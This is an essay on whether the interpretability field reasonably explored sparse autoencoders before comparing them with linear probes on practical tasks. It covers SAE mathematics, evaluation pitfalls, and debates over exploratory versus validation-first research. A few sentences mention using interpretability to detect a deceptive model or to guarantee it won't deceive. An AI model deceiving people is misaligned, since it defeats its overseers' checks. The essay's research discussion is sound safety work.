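# Was it reasonable to explore sparse autoencoders before testing them on practical tasks?

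## Sparse autoencoders and the decision being judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units from a very large set. Researchers took up the method in 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks inside AI models to work out how they compute their answers. The method appealed to them because people could understand what many of the units represented. One unit is active on legal terms, for example, and another on DNA sequences. Over the next year and a half, a large part of the field's effort went into SAEs. Most comparisons with simpler tools on practical tasks came in 2024 and 2025, and SAEs often did poorly in them. Whether the field should have run such comparisons first is a question about how to choose research under uncertainty.

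### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which hold the results of the model's computation so far. In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit called a neuron. Researchers can see all of these numbers but don't know what they mean, as Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

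Examining neurons one by one to see what each responds to works only occasionally, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

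The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space rather than to a single axis. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to each other, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, activating one concept makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If each concept is rarely active, interference is also rare, and the benefit of storing more concepts outweighs the errors it causes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always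 active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carried over to real networks.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and still got such neurons, which they explain with a small calculation. In their example, a single neuron either fires or doesn't, and four equally common inputs are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the model predicts that input's token perfectly but must split its prediction among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two inputs, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about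 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two inputs. This was one reason to look for better units in an already trained model instead of changing the model itself.

### How the autoencoder works

Call the activations of one layer on one token x, a list of *d* numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard form of 2023, the encoder, the decoder and the loss that training minimises are:

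z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that this latent adds to the rebuilt activations x̂. The loss adds the squared difference between x and x̂, which measures rebuilding error, to a penalty on the L1 norm of z, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the rebuilding error. Researchers also have to control the length of the columns of D, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match.

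A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and the term doesn't imply that the unit matches a human concept. Many papers say "feature" instead, but people use that word for several different ideas, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so a person or, often, another language model has to read the texts on which a latent is active and guess what they share.

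A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three concepts, A, B and C, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and training has found exactly these directions. They form both the columns of D and the rows of E, an arrangement used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Let b be zero, every entry of c be −0.2, and λ be 0.4.

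On another token, only B is present, with strength 2, so x = (−1.2, 1.6). Both neurons are active, and neither one shows that a single concept is responsible. The encoder multiplies x by each direction, entry by entry, and sums the results, which gives −1.2 for A, 2.0 for B and −0.56 for C. Subtracting 0.2 and applying ReLU gives z = (0, 1.8, 0). The decoder returns 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.08, 1.44). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04, the L1 norm is 1.8, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.76.

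Latents that copied the two neurons, up to sign, would rebuild x perfectly, but two of them would be active, with an L1 norm of 2.8 and a loss of 1.12. This higher loss steers training towards one direction per concept. The penalty also shrinks the concept's latent to 1.8, when the true value is 2. Setting c to zero would make the reconstruction exact but raise the loss slightly, to 0.80. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest latents on each token, a design they call TopK.

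Suppose next that A, with strength 1, is added to B. Then x = (−0.2, 1.6) and the encoder gives z = (0, 1.2, 0). It fails to detect A because B's direction points partly away from A's and cancels it. The squared error is 0.68 and the squared length of x is 2.60, so the autoencoder still accounts for about 74% of the squared length while missing one of the two concepts.

### Why good scores do not show usefulness

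Two scores follow from the equations. Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activations differ from the originals, though papers often report the reverse, the share of variance explained. Sparsity, or L0, is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 in the example. The loss uses the L1 norm in place of L0 because it is easier to train on. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and explained at least 65% of the variance.

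Usefulness has to be measured differently. A downstream task, such as detecting harmful requests, has a measurable result that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Google DeepMind uses "proxy task" to mean a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal. Some tasks involve steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Others are out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ in kind from the training data, such as new tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. In each case the result means little without a baseline, which is a simpler or established method given the same task. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a team that had hoped the autoencoders would outperform other methods reports that promising results repeatedly misled it, then disappeared once the team looked hard for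 a strong baseline.

The most important baseline here is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit one weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. In the toy layer, a probe with weights (1, 0.75) scores 0 on the token with B alone and 1 on the token with A and B, so it detects A, the concept that the autoencoder lost. The numbers are contrived, and the probe also has an advantage over the autoencoder because someone already knew that A was worth looking for and had examples of it. A probe doesn't help when nobody knows what to look for.

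An autoencoder can do perfectly on both reconstruction error and L0 and still be worthless. Gao and colleagues point out that with unlimited latents, one active at a time, an autoencoder could give every possible activation its own latent. Error would be zero and L0 would be 1, but the result would be a lookup table with no structure in it.

Greater sparsity can also make latents less meaningful well before that limit. Nanda's example is a model that represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". Both concepts are active on the word *elephant*. An autoencoder can use one fewer active latent there if the elephant latent also encodes the first letter, which leaves another latent for "starts with E, except *elephant*". Researchers call this feature absorption, and it improves L0 but makes the list of latents harder to use.

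How good an autoencoder's reconstruction looks also depends on what it is compared with. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and put its rebuilt activations back into the model. It scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By another measure, GPT-4 with the same rebuilt activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

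The most direct evidence came much later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four current autoencoder designs on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it found nearly every direction when all were equally common. On real language models, they also trained autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values, and one of these scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. So even a good interpretability score is weak evidence that training has found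 the model's own units.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that these scores tend not to distinguish: that the method recovers the right structure, that people can interpret the latents, that the latents reflect what the model computes, and that they help with a task. Success on one does not imply success on another, so an autoencoder that does worse than a probe at detecting harmful requests may still be better for noticing something nobody had thought to look for.

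### Three decisions

The main events took place over about eighteen months. In September and October 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, working on small open models, and Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, both reported latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team then made scaling the method up "a major priority", and by May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed with GPT-4 in June. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. Nanda recalls "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the DeepMind team, reported that autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and gave fundamental work on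 them a lower priority. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, took this as the turning point, though research on the method continued.

The early work on sparse autoencoders involved at least three decisions, though people who argue about this history often treat them as one. The decisions required different amounts of resources, and a person can defend one and reject another.

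Starting with small explorations took few resources. If the idea had been worthless, a handful of people would have lost some months of work. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and decomposed a part of it with 512 neurons. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which were tiny by the standards of the time.

Training very large dictionaries (a dictionary is the full set of an autoencoder's directions) took far more computing. Nanda estimates that DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for one mid-sized model took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing as training GPT-3, and he says that Anthropic and OpenAI went further in some of their papers. Some of the computing went into units that did nothing, since about 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder were never active in a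 sample of ten million tokens. Still, part of this work tested whether the method would function on a large model at all, which nobody knew in late 2023 and which work on a one-layer model could not settle.

Committing much of the field to autoencoders meant giving up other projects those people would have done. It is also the hardest of the three to hold anyone responsible for, since it resulted from many separate choices by teams, mentors and newcomers, each looking at what the others were doing. Smith and colleagues think the large investment was most justified by the hope that autoencoders would transform everything else the field wanted to do. With that hope fading, they speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested.

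Exploration here means a few small projects to find out what a method does, while commitment means devoting a large share of a field's people and computing to it. The alternative policy is a validation-first protocol, which requires a method to pass predefined comparisons with baselines before it receives large investment. Such a rule could still allow exploration, and how much it would have changed depends on what counts as "large".

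### What "reasonable" means

A decision counts as reasonable here if it made sense given what people could have known at the time, however it turned out. A research project with a one-in-ten chance of an enormous benefit can be well worth trying, even though nine times out of ten it will look like a mistake afterwards. Nanda judges his own choice in this way. He thinks it was right to see how far the ambitious version of interpretability could go, and also that it hasn't worked out very well. He led one of the teams, so he isn't a neutral judge, but these two views are consistent. Similarly, if the autoencoders had beaten every baseline in 2025, that alone would not have shown that skipping the comparisons in 2023 was wise.

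Pursuing an idea because it is promising requires much less evidence than accepting it as true. A researcher in 2023 could sensibly spend a year working on sparse autoencoders while thinking they would probably disappoint.

Researchers deserve some allowance because the field was preparadigmatic, meaning it had no agreed methods, problems or measures of success. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions of a "feature" in 2022 and warned against settling on one too early. As late as 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field's conceptual foundations were "not yet established". Bricken and colleagues said they had looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working but "have yet to find anything satisfactory". Because the field had no standard test, exploring autoencoders without one was not the negligence it would have been in a mature field.

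But "what people could have known" includes what they could have learned with modest effort, as well as what they already knew. Researchers in 2023 knew how to train a linear probe, a technique much older than the autoencoder work, and Cunningham and colleagues were already comparing the interpretability scores of their latents with those of random directions and other standard decompositions. If a comparison on a practical task would have taken a few weeks and given a trustworthy answer, not running it counts against the decision, even though nobody had the answer yet.

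## Why exploring first looked sensible in late 2023

By the end of October 2023, the case for sparse autoencoders rested mainly on a preliminary report from December 2022 and two papers from that autumn. Both papers compared the method with alternatives, but not with the ones that later outperformed it.

### Recovering known directions from artificial data

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, an autoencoder might find those directions or a different set that rebuilds the activations just as well. Nobody can directly check which it found in a real model, because nobody knows the true directions. So Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), then at the AI safety company Conjecture, made artificial activations for their report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions and added up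 a few of them for each data point. Some directions appeared more often than others, and certain directions tended to appear together.

After training an autoencoder on these data, they compared every true direction gᵢ with the learned directions dⱼ. Their score was the average best match:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

Here n is the number of true directions, and the cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Recovery was almost complete across a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well and still miss the true directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak.

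Their results on a real model were much less clear. The true directions in a real model aren't known, so they relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data. For example, two dictionaries of different sizes should largely agree if both have found the true directions, since two wrong dictionaries would have no reason to match. On a small six-layer language model, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. Dead latents, which never activate, had appeared in the artificial data when a dictionary was too large, but none appeared here even in the largest dictionaries. The team couldn't tell whether the method had worked, and they openly asked whether to continue, since applying it to the largest models might take more compute than training those models.

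In a later comment on the report, Sharkey called the language-model results "underwhelming" and strongly suspected that the team had trained the autoencoders too little. He also regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which had made good settings harder to find. But the artificial-data result held up in replications. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), a replication from June, mentions two others, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, and more promising signs from a follow-up on extremely small language models.

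### Comparisons with other ways of splitting activations

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, used a procedure from OpenAI to score many latents without reading examples for each one. GPT-4 saw five short passages on which a latent was strongly active and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half random. The latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied a lot. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

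They scored 150 units from each method. The alternatives were the individual entries of the activations, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. ICA looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve, as the values of a rarely active concept would be.

In the early layers, the autoencoder's latents scored far above the alternatives, but the advantage shrank deeper in the model. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely better than the alternatives. ICA converged slowly, so the team ran it on only about 4 million activations, compared with 5 to 50 million in a typical autoencoder run. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the scoring might be partly at fault in late layers, where a unit is often best explained by its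 effect on the output, because the scoring models weren't given information about that effect.

Their other main experiment came closer to a practical task. A language model reads that Alice and Bob went to a shop and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should predict "Bob". The researchers ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents. They then ran the original sentence and changed a chosen set F of latents to the values from the second version:

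x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (z̄ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Here z̄ⱼ is the latent's value in the "Vanessa" version and zⱼ its value in the original. If a few latents encode the recipient's identity, changing only those should make the model's predictions resemble its predictions for "Vanessa". Changing latents brought the predictions within a given distance of the "Vanessa" ones with fewer and smaller changes than PCA directions required. An autoencoder without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

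In the toy layer from the previous section, suppose the original token contains B with strength 2, so x = (−1.2, 1.6) and z = (0, 1.8, 0). Suppose the second version contains A with strength 1, so its activations are (1, 0) and its latents are (0.8, 0, 0). Changing both latents gives x′ = (0.68, 0.16), which is close to (1, 0) but not equal to it, because the formula cannot correct the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same limit in the real model, where sparser dictionaries left a larger gap however many latents they changed.

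They reported other reasons for caution. When they replaced the activations of one layer in the smaller model with the rebuilt ones, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the autoencoder had lost a good deal of what the model used. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. They also found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no point at which the trade-off suddenly improved. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations.

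### Human ratings and a shuffled model

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement at least as much as any automated measure, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A neuron can seem to have a single meaning if a reader looks only at its strongest examples, so the team divided each unit's activity into eleven ranges, from weak to strong. Jermyn separately scored 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which meant Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

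That is a large difference, but it came from one rater, who was also an author, and neurons were a weak baseline because they are so hard to read. Latents also did better than neurons on an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude used a written explanation of each unit to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

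The paper also examines in detail a few latents that the team chose because they were easy to check. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the team trained a second model from a different random starting point, its autoencoder had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent. Setting the Arabic latent to its maximum also changed the model's output in line with the team's interpretation.

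One worry was that the latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the others, and concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure. This was a good control to run in 2023, but they describe judging the results by inspection. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that autoencoders got broadly similar scores on standard quality measures for random and trained models.

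### What the comparisons left out

The two papers tested whether sparse autoencoders split activations into more readable parts than other methods that start without labels. Individual neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA were suitable baselines because none of them needs labelled examples. The evidence on this question was better than critics sometimes suggest. The latents scored higher than the baselines in human and automated ratings, on two different models and with several controls.

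The main experiments in the two papers did not compare latents with a linear probe. They also did not test whether latents could detect harmful requests, work on out-of-distribution data, or steer a model better than a direction computed from contrasting prompts. But Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would, among other things, make it possible to monitor a model for a particular latent and change the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Their Arabic experiment was already a simple form of steering, and it showed that the latent had an effect, but not whether an easier method would have had the same one.

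Exploring first looked sensible partly because the models being studied were small. A one-layer model has little understanding of harmful intent to detect, so a convincing safety test would have needed a larger model and an autoencoder trained on it. But even a small model can distinguish Arabic from Hebrew, and it would have been easy to train a probe to do so.

### What success would have meant

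According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up sparse autoencoders because they might lead to "an interpretable representation of any activation". With such a representation, researchers could read a short list of labelled concepts from the activations at any layer, on any text. They might check whether a model was being deceptive by looking for a concept related to deception, or see how it reached an answer by following the concepts from layer to layer. A single tool would have made many projects easier, including ones nobody had thought of yet.

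Cunningham and colleagues mentioned an even bigger possibility, enumerative safety, which they called an "ambitious dream". Some researchers hoped to list everything that a model represents, which even a perfectly accurate probe can't do, and use the list to guarantee that the model wouldn't do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

Nanda said in the 80,000 Hours interview that early in his career he had studied a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. By examining its weights, he found that it used an unexpected method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. This made him think researchers might be able to understand everything important in much larger models too. He thought there was a good chance they would fall short, but a large enough chance of getting very far to make trying worthwhile.

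He applied similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders, which he thought "could be a game changer" and deserved a lot of effort. They appealed to him partly because they revealed things he hadn't expected. For instance, Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had three latents for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One was for digits within Base64 text, and another for Base64 that encoded ordinary writing. If a very weak model contained distinctions like these, it was natural to wonder what a strong one contained.

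Nanda was speaking in 2025, and people's memories of how confident they once were aren't very reliable. But his account fits the 2023 papers, which show a method that was producing surprising results and was still far from explaining a whole model.

### The argument for exploring first

Put together, these considerations give an argument that doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders having been likely to succeed:

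- Finding out what the method could do was cheap.
- If it worked fully, it would help with almost everything else in the field.
- Nobody had an agreed measure of whether it was working.
- An early version of a method can fail a test that a mature version would pass.
- So it made sense to develop the method and study what it found before making it compete with established tools.

Exploring first looked sensible partly because sparse autoencoders took little compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues could train one in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and they needed no labelled data. But this holds only for small models, so it can't justify the autoencoders with millions of latents that companies trained later.

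Researchers needed a reason to choose sparse autoencoders beyond their potential benefits, because many unlikely ideas would be very useful if they worked. Bricken and colleagues had a fairly good reason, since they had tried the obvious alternatives. They had failed to get readable neurons by training models without superposition, and had found that standard dictionary learning methods had serious problems with overfitting. They also worried that more powerful methods might recover information from the activations that the model itself couldn't use. A sparse autoencoder was simple, could handle large amounts of data, and resembled the layers it was meant to explain.

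Sparse autoencoders were hard to evaluate. Bricken and colleagues hoped that the best autoencoder would be the one that described the data with the least total information, but this measure didn't generally match their impression of which latents were interpretable. They considered a stricter test that would replace a model's activations with values a language model predicted from written explanations of the latents. They estimated that a simple version of this test would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens.

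Still, none of this prevented researchers from testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They could measure the error rate of an Arabic text detector without defining a "feature". Bricken and colleagues had already written a program that scored text for Arabic script, and found a correlation of 0.74 between its scores and their latent. They could have added a probe to that comparison without a theory of interpretability. I think this is the weakest part of the argument, because being unable to measure everything they cared about didn't justify leaving out what they could measure.

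An early test of sparse autoencoders would have measured the team's inexperience as much as the idea. If a team had decided in December 2022 to drop the method unless it worked on a language model, the method would have failed, probably because of short training and a badly chosen penalty. Within ten months, two teams had much better results.

A supporter can give the same excuse after every failure. Nanda imagines a colleague who promises that the method will match probes in a year and be dramatically better the year after. He calls this "kind of an unfalsifiable position", but admits it could be true. The excuse is reasonable if the supporter names a particular defect to fix and a date for trying again. Sharkey could name the defects in the 2022 experiment, and others soon got better results.

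### Pursuit, acceptance and fields without a paradigm

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave this kind of reasoning a standard form in 1977. As *Scientific Promise* (2026) explains, he separated the context of acceptance, in which scientists choose a theory to treat "as if it were true", from the context of pursuit, in which they choose what to work on. Scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". For example, the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was worth investigating when most research still pointed to stomach acid. Conversely, a well-established theory may leave researchers with little to discover.

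In late 2023, researchers were far from having enough evidence to accept sparse autoencoders, but the case for pursuing them was much stronger. Accepting them would have meant treating latents as the real units of a model's computation, and Bricken and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether models have such units. Laudan thought it rational to pursue an approach that is making faster progress than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer problems so far. Sparse autoencoders had gone from an unclear result on one small language model to clear advantages over several other methods in less than a year.

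But a good reason for some researchers to pursue an idea doesn't justify everyone pursuing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) treats pursuit as an economic question, so the time and effort an idea takes matter as well as its promise. The first few teams to try a new method learn a great deal, but a twentieth probably learns less while giving up just as much other work. Nanda thinks the field focused too much on sparse autoencoders, even if the only goal was to discover unexpected things inside models, which is what the autoencoders do best. Large commitments also blur Laudan's distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it, because people who build further tools out of latents are acting as if the latents were right, whatever they say they believe.

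Thomas Kuhn's account of young sciences partly supports giving interpretability some leeway in 2023. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that gives a field shared problems and standards for solving them. Before a field has one, rival schools start from different foundations and disagree about which facts matter. A new paradigm has solved only a few problems when its first followers adopt it, so they choose it largely for its promise.

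Yet Kuhn's account of rival schools suggests that a field without a paradigm should contain varied approaches, whereas interpretability became less varied as researchers crowded into one method. It's also unclear how a field gets a paradigm without solving problems that people outside one school can recognise. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that success on measurable tasks is what proves a field has become paradigmatic. If so, the lack of a paradigm was a reason to look for such tasks early, even if nobody could yet agree on the right ones.

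### Later defences of open-ended research

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, urged researchers to check their work against proxy tasks and to limit open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks at a time. Several people responded by defending a freer approach. Their arguments bear on whether exploring first made sense, but they aren't evidence of what anyone believed in 2023, because the people making them already knew how the comparisons of 2024 and 2025 had turned out.

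In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact or by whether it will be useful within ten years. He thinks this steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also considers mechanistic interpretability one of only about two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good, because it aims at principled understanding.

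Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Ngo's examples, which include Newton and Darwin, also have a selection problem, since most of the people whose curiosity led nowhere have been forgotten. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to do it. But the team argues that it is hard to work out which ideas are the great ones, and that researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it.

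Ngo was criticising demands for a theory of impact, and comparing a latent with a probe doesn't require one. The comparison checks a claim about the latent, much as Darwin checked his claims against pigeons and barnacles. Ngo's argument is a good defence of choosing to study superposition without knowing where it would lead, but it does little to justify leaving out a baseline such as a probe.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on scaling sparse autoencoders, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding is more likely than a quick fix to carry over to future models, or at least to give some warning before a safety method fails. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but says research is about making "big bets with big payoffs".

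Gao calls open-ended work "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", but says that a healthy field also needs good measurements. He prefers measurements internal to interpretability. One replaces the activations with predictions from written explanations, a test that Bricken and colleagues had found too resource-intensive. Another checks whether a proposed circuit, meaning a small set of connected parts, is enough to produce a behaviour. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers have to begin with weaker versions and gradually make them harder.

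Gao's main example of progress compares circuits. In 2022, researchers explained the Alice-and-Bob behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. That is impressive, but as Gao points out, the team did it by training new models to be easy to interpret. The result supports ambitious research in general more than it supports the large investment in sparse autoencoders.

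The first commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable, because a capable model reflects much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of that in mind. The commenter adds that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still wants the field to do some of this research, so the dispute is partly about how much.

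Jack Lindsey, who leads a five-person team at Anthropic, draws on his team's work to defend exploring first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says his team starts with an interesting question, tries many tools and follows its curiosity until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking the result at the end but not very helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", about the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. The direction gave them their first things to test, such as whether holding the model to it would make the model harder to trick into harmful behaviour. It was the first principal component, so it came from PCA, one of the methods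 that had produced less readable results than sparse autoencoders in 2023.

The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's approach works unusually well for his group because its members have excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. The DeepMind team doesn't expect most researchers to have those advantages. Anthropic's team had some of them in 2023, which makes its early exploration easier to defend than the rush of other groups that followed. Lindsey's approach also still ends with a test. The Assistant project reached that stage after a month or two of exploration, while DeepMind published its comparison of autoencoders and probes on harmful requests about seventeen months after Bricken and colleagues' paper.

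## Why critics wanted baselines and practical tests first

Critics were calling for comparisons like DeepMind's before work on sparse autoencoders began. Two popular interpretability methods had already produced convincing results for the wrong reasons. From early 2023, critics also asked the field to show that its tools could do something useful, and do it better than simpler tools.

### Two methods that had already misled people

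A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. People had trusted these maps because they looked right. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on anything the model had learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the upper layers, nearest the output, and drew the maps again. A model with scrambled weights can't recognise anything, so its maps should have changed a great deal. Some methods' maps did, but other methods, including guided backpropagation, kept producing much the same picture after the upper layers were randomised, because they were largely tracing edges in the image.

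A year later, John Hewitt and Percy Liang found a similar problem with probes, which later became the main baseline for sparse autoencoders. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a model's activations might show that the model represents grammar, or the probe might have memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave the same probes a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. The model couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could only predict them by memorising them. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. Linear probes were more selective than larger ones.

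*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists many failures of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues got a comparable result from a language model with random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, they found several principal components that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some accuracy. They recommend comparing every finding with the same analysis of a random model, but call this "a very low bar". A method that passes has detected something the model learned in training, which may still not be useful.

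By 2023, sparse autoencoder researchers were already using randomized models as controls. Bricken and colleagues ran a control with shuffled weights, and Sam Marks and two collaborators did something similar with a 70-million-parameter model. Marks described the results in a December 2023 comment on a dialogue about interpretability. The best latents from the random model responded to single tokens, and most of the others were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. The latents from the trained model looked much better. Neither group had yet compared latents with a simpler tool on a practical task.

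### Judging interpretability as an engineer would

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, argued for such comparisons in a series of posts that began with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* in February 2023, seven months before the first of the two autumn papers on sparse autoencoders. He proposed judging an interpretation by whether it helps someone do something with the model.

One of Casper's examples is a neuron in an image model that seems to respond to dogs. A researcher who calls it a dog neuron after looking at a visualisation has only a hypothesis. Showing that the neuron is more active on photographs of dogs is better evidence, but the neuron could be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. Casper would be impressed if removing the neuron stopped the model from recognising dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of images, without affecting its other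 abilities.

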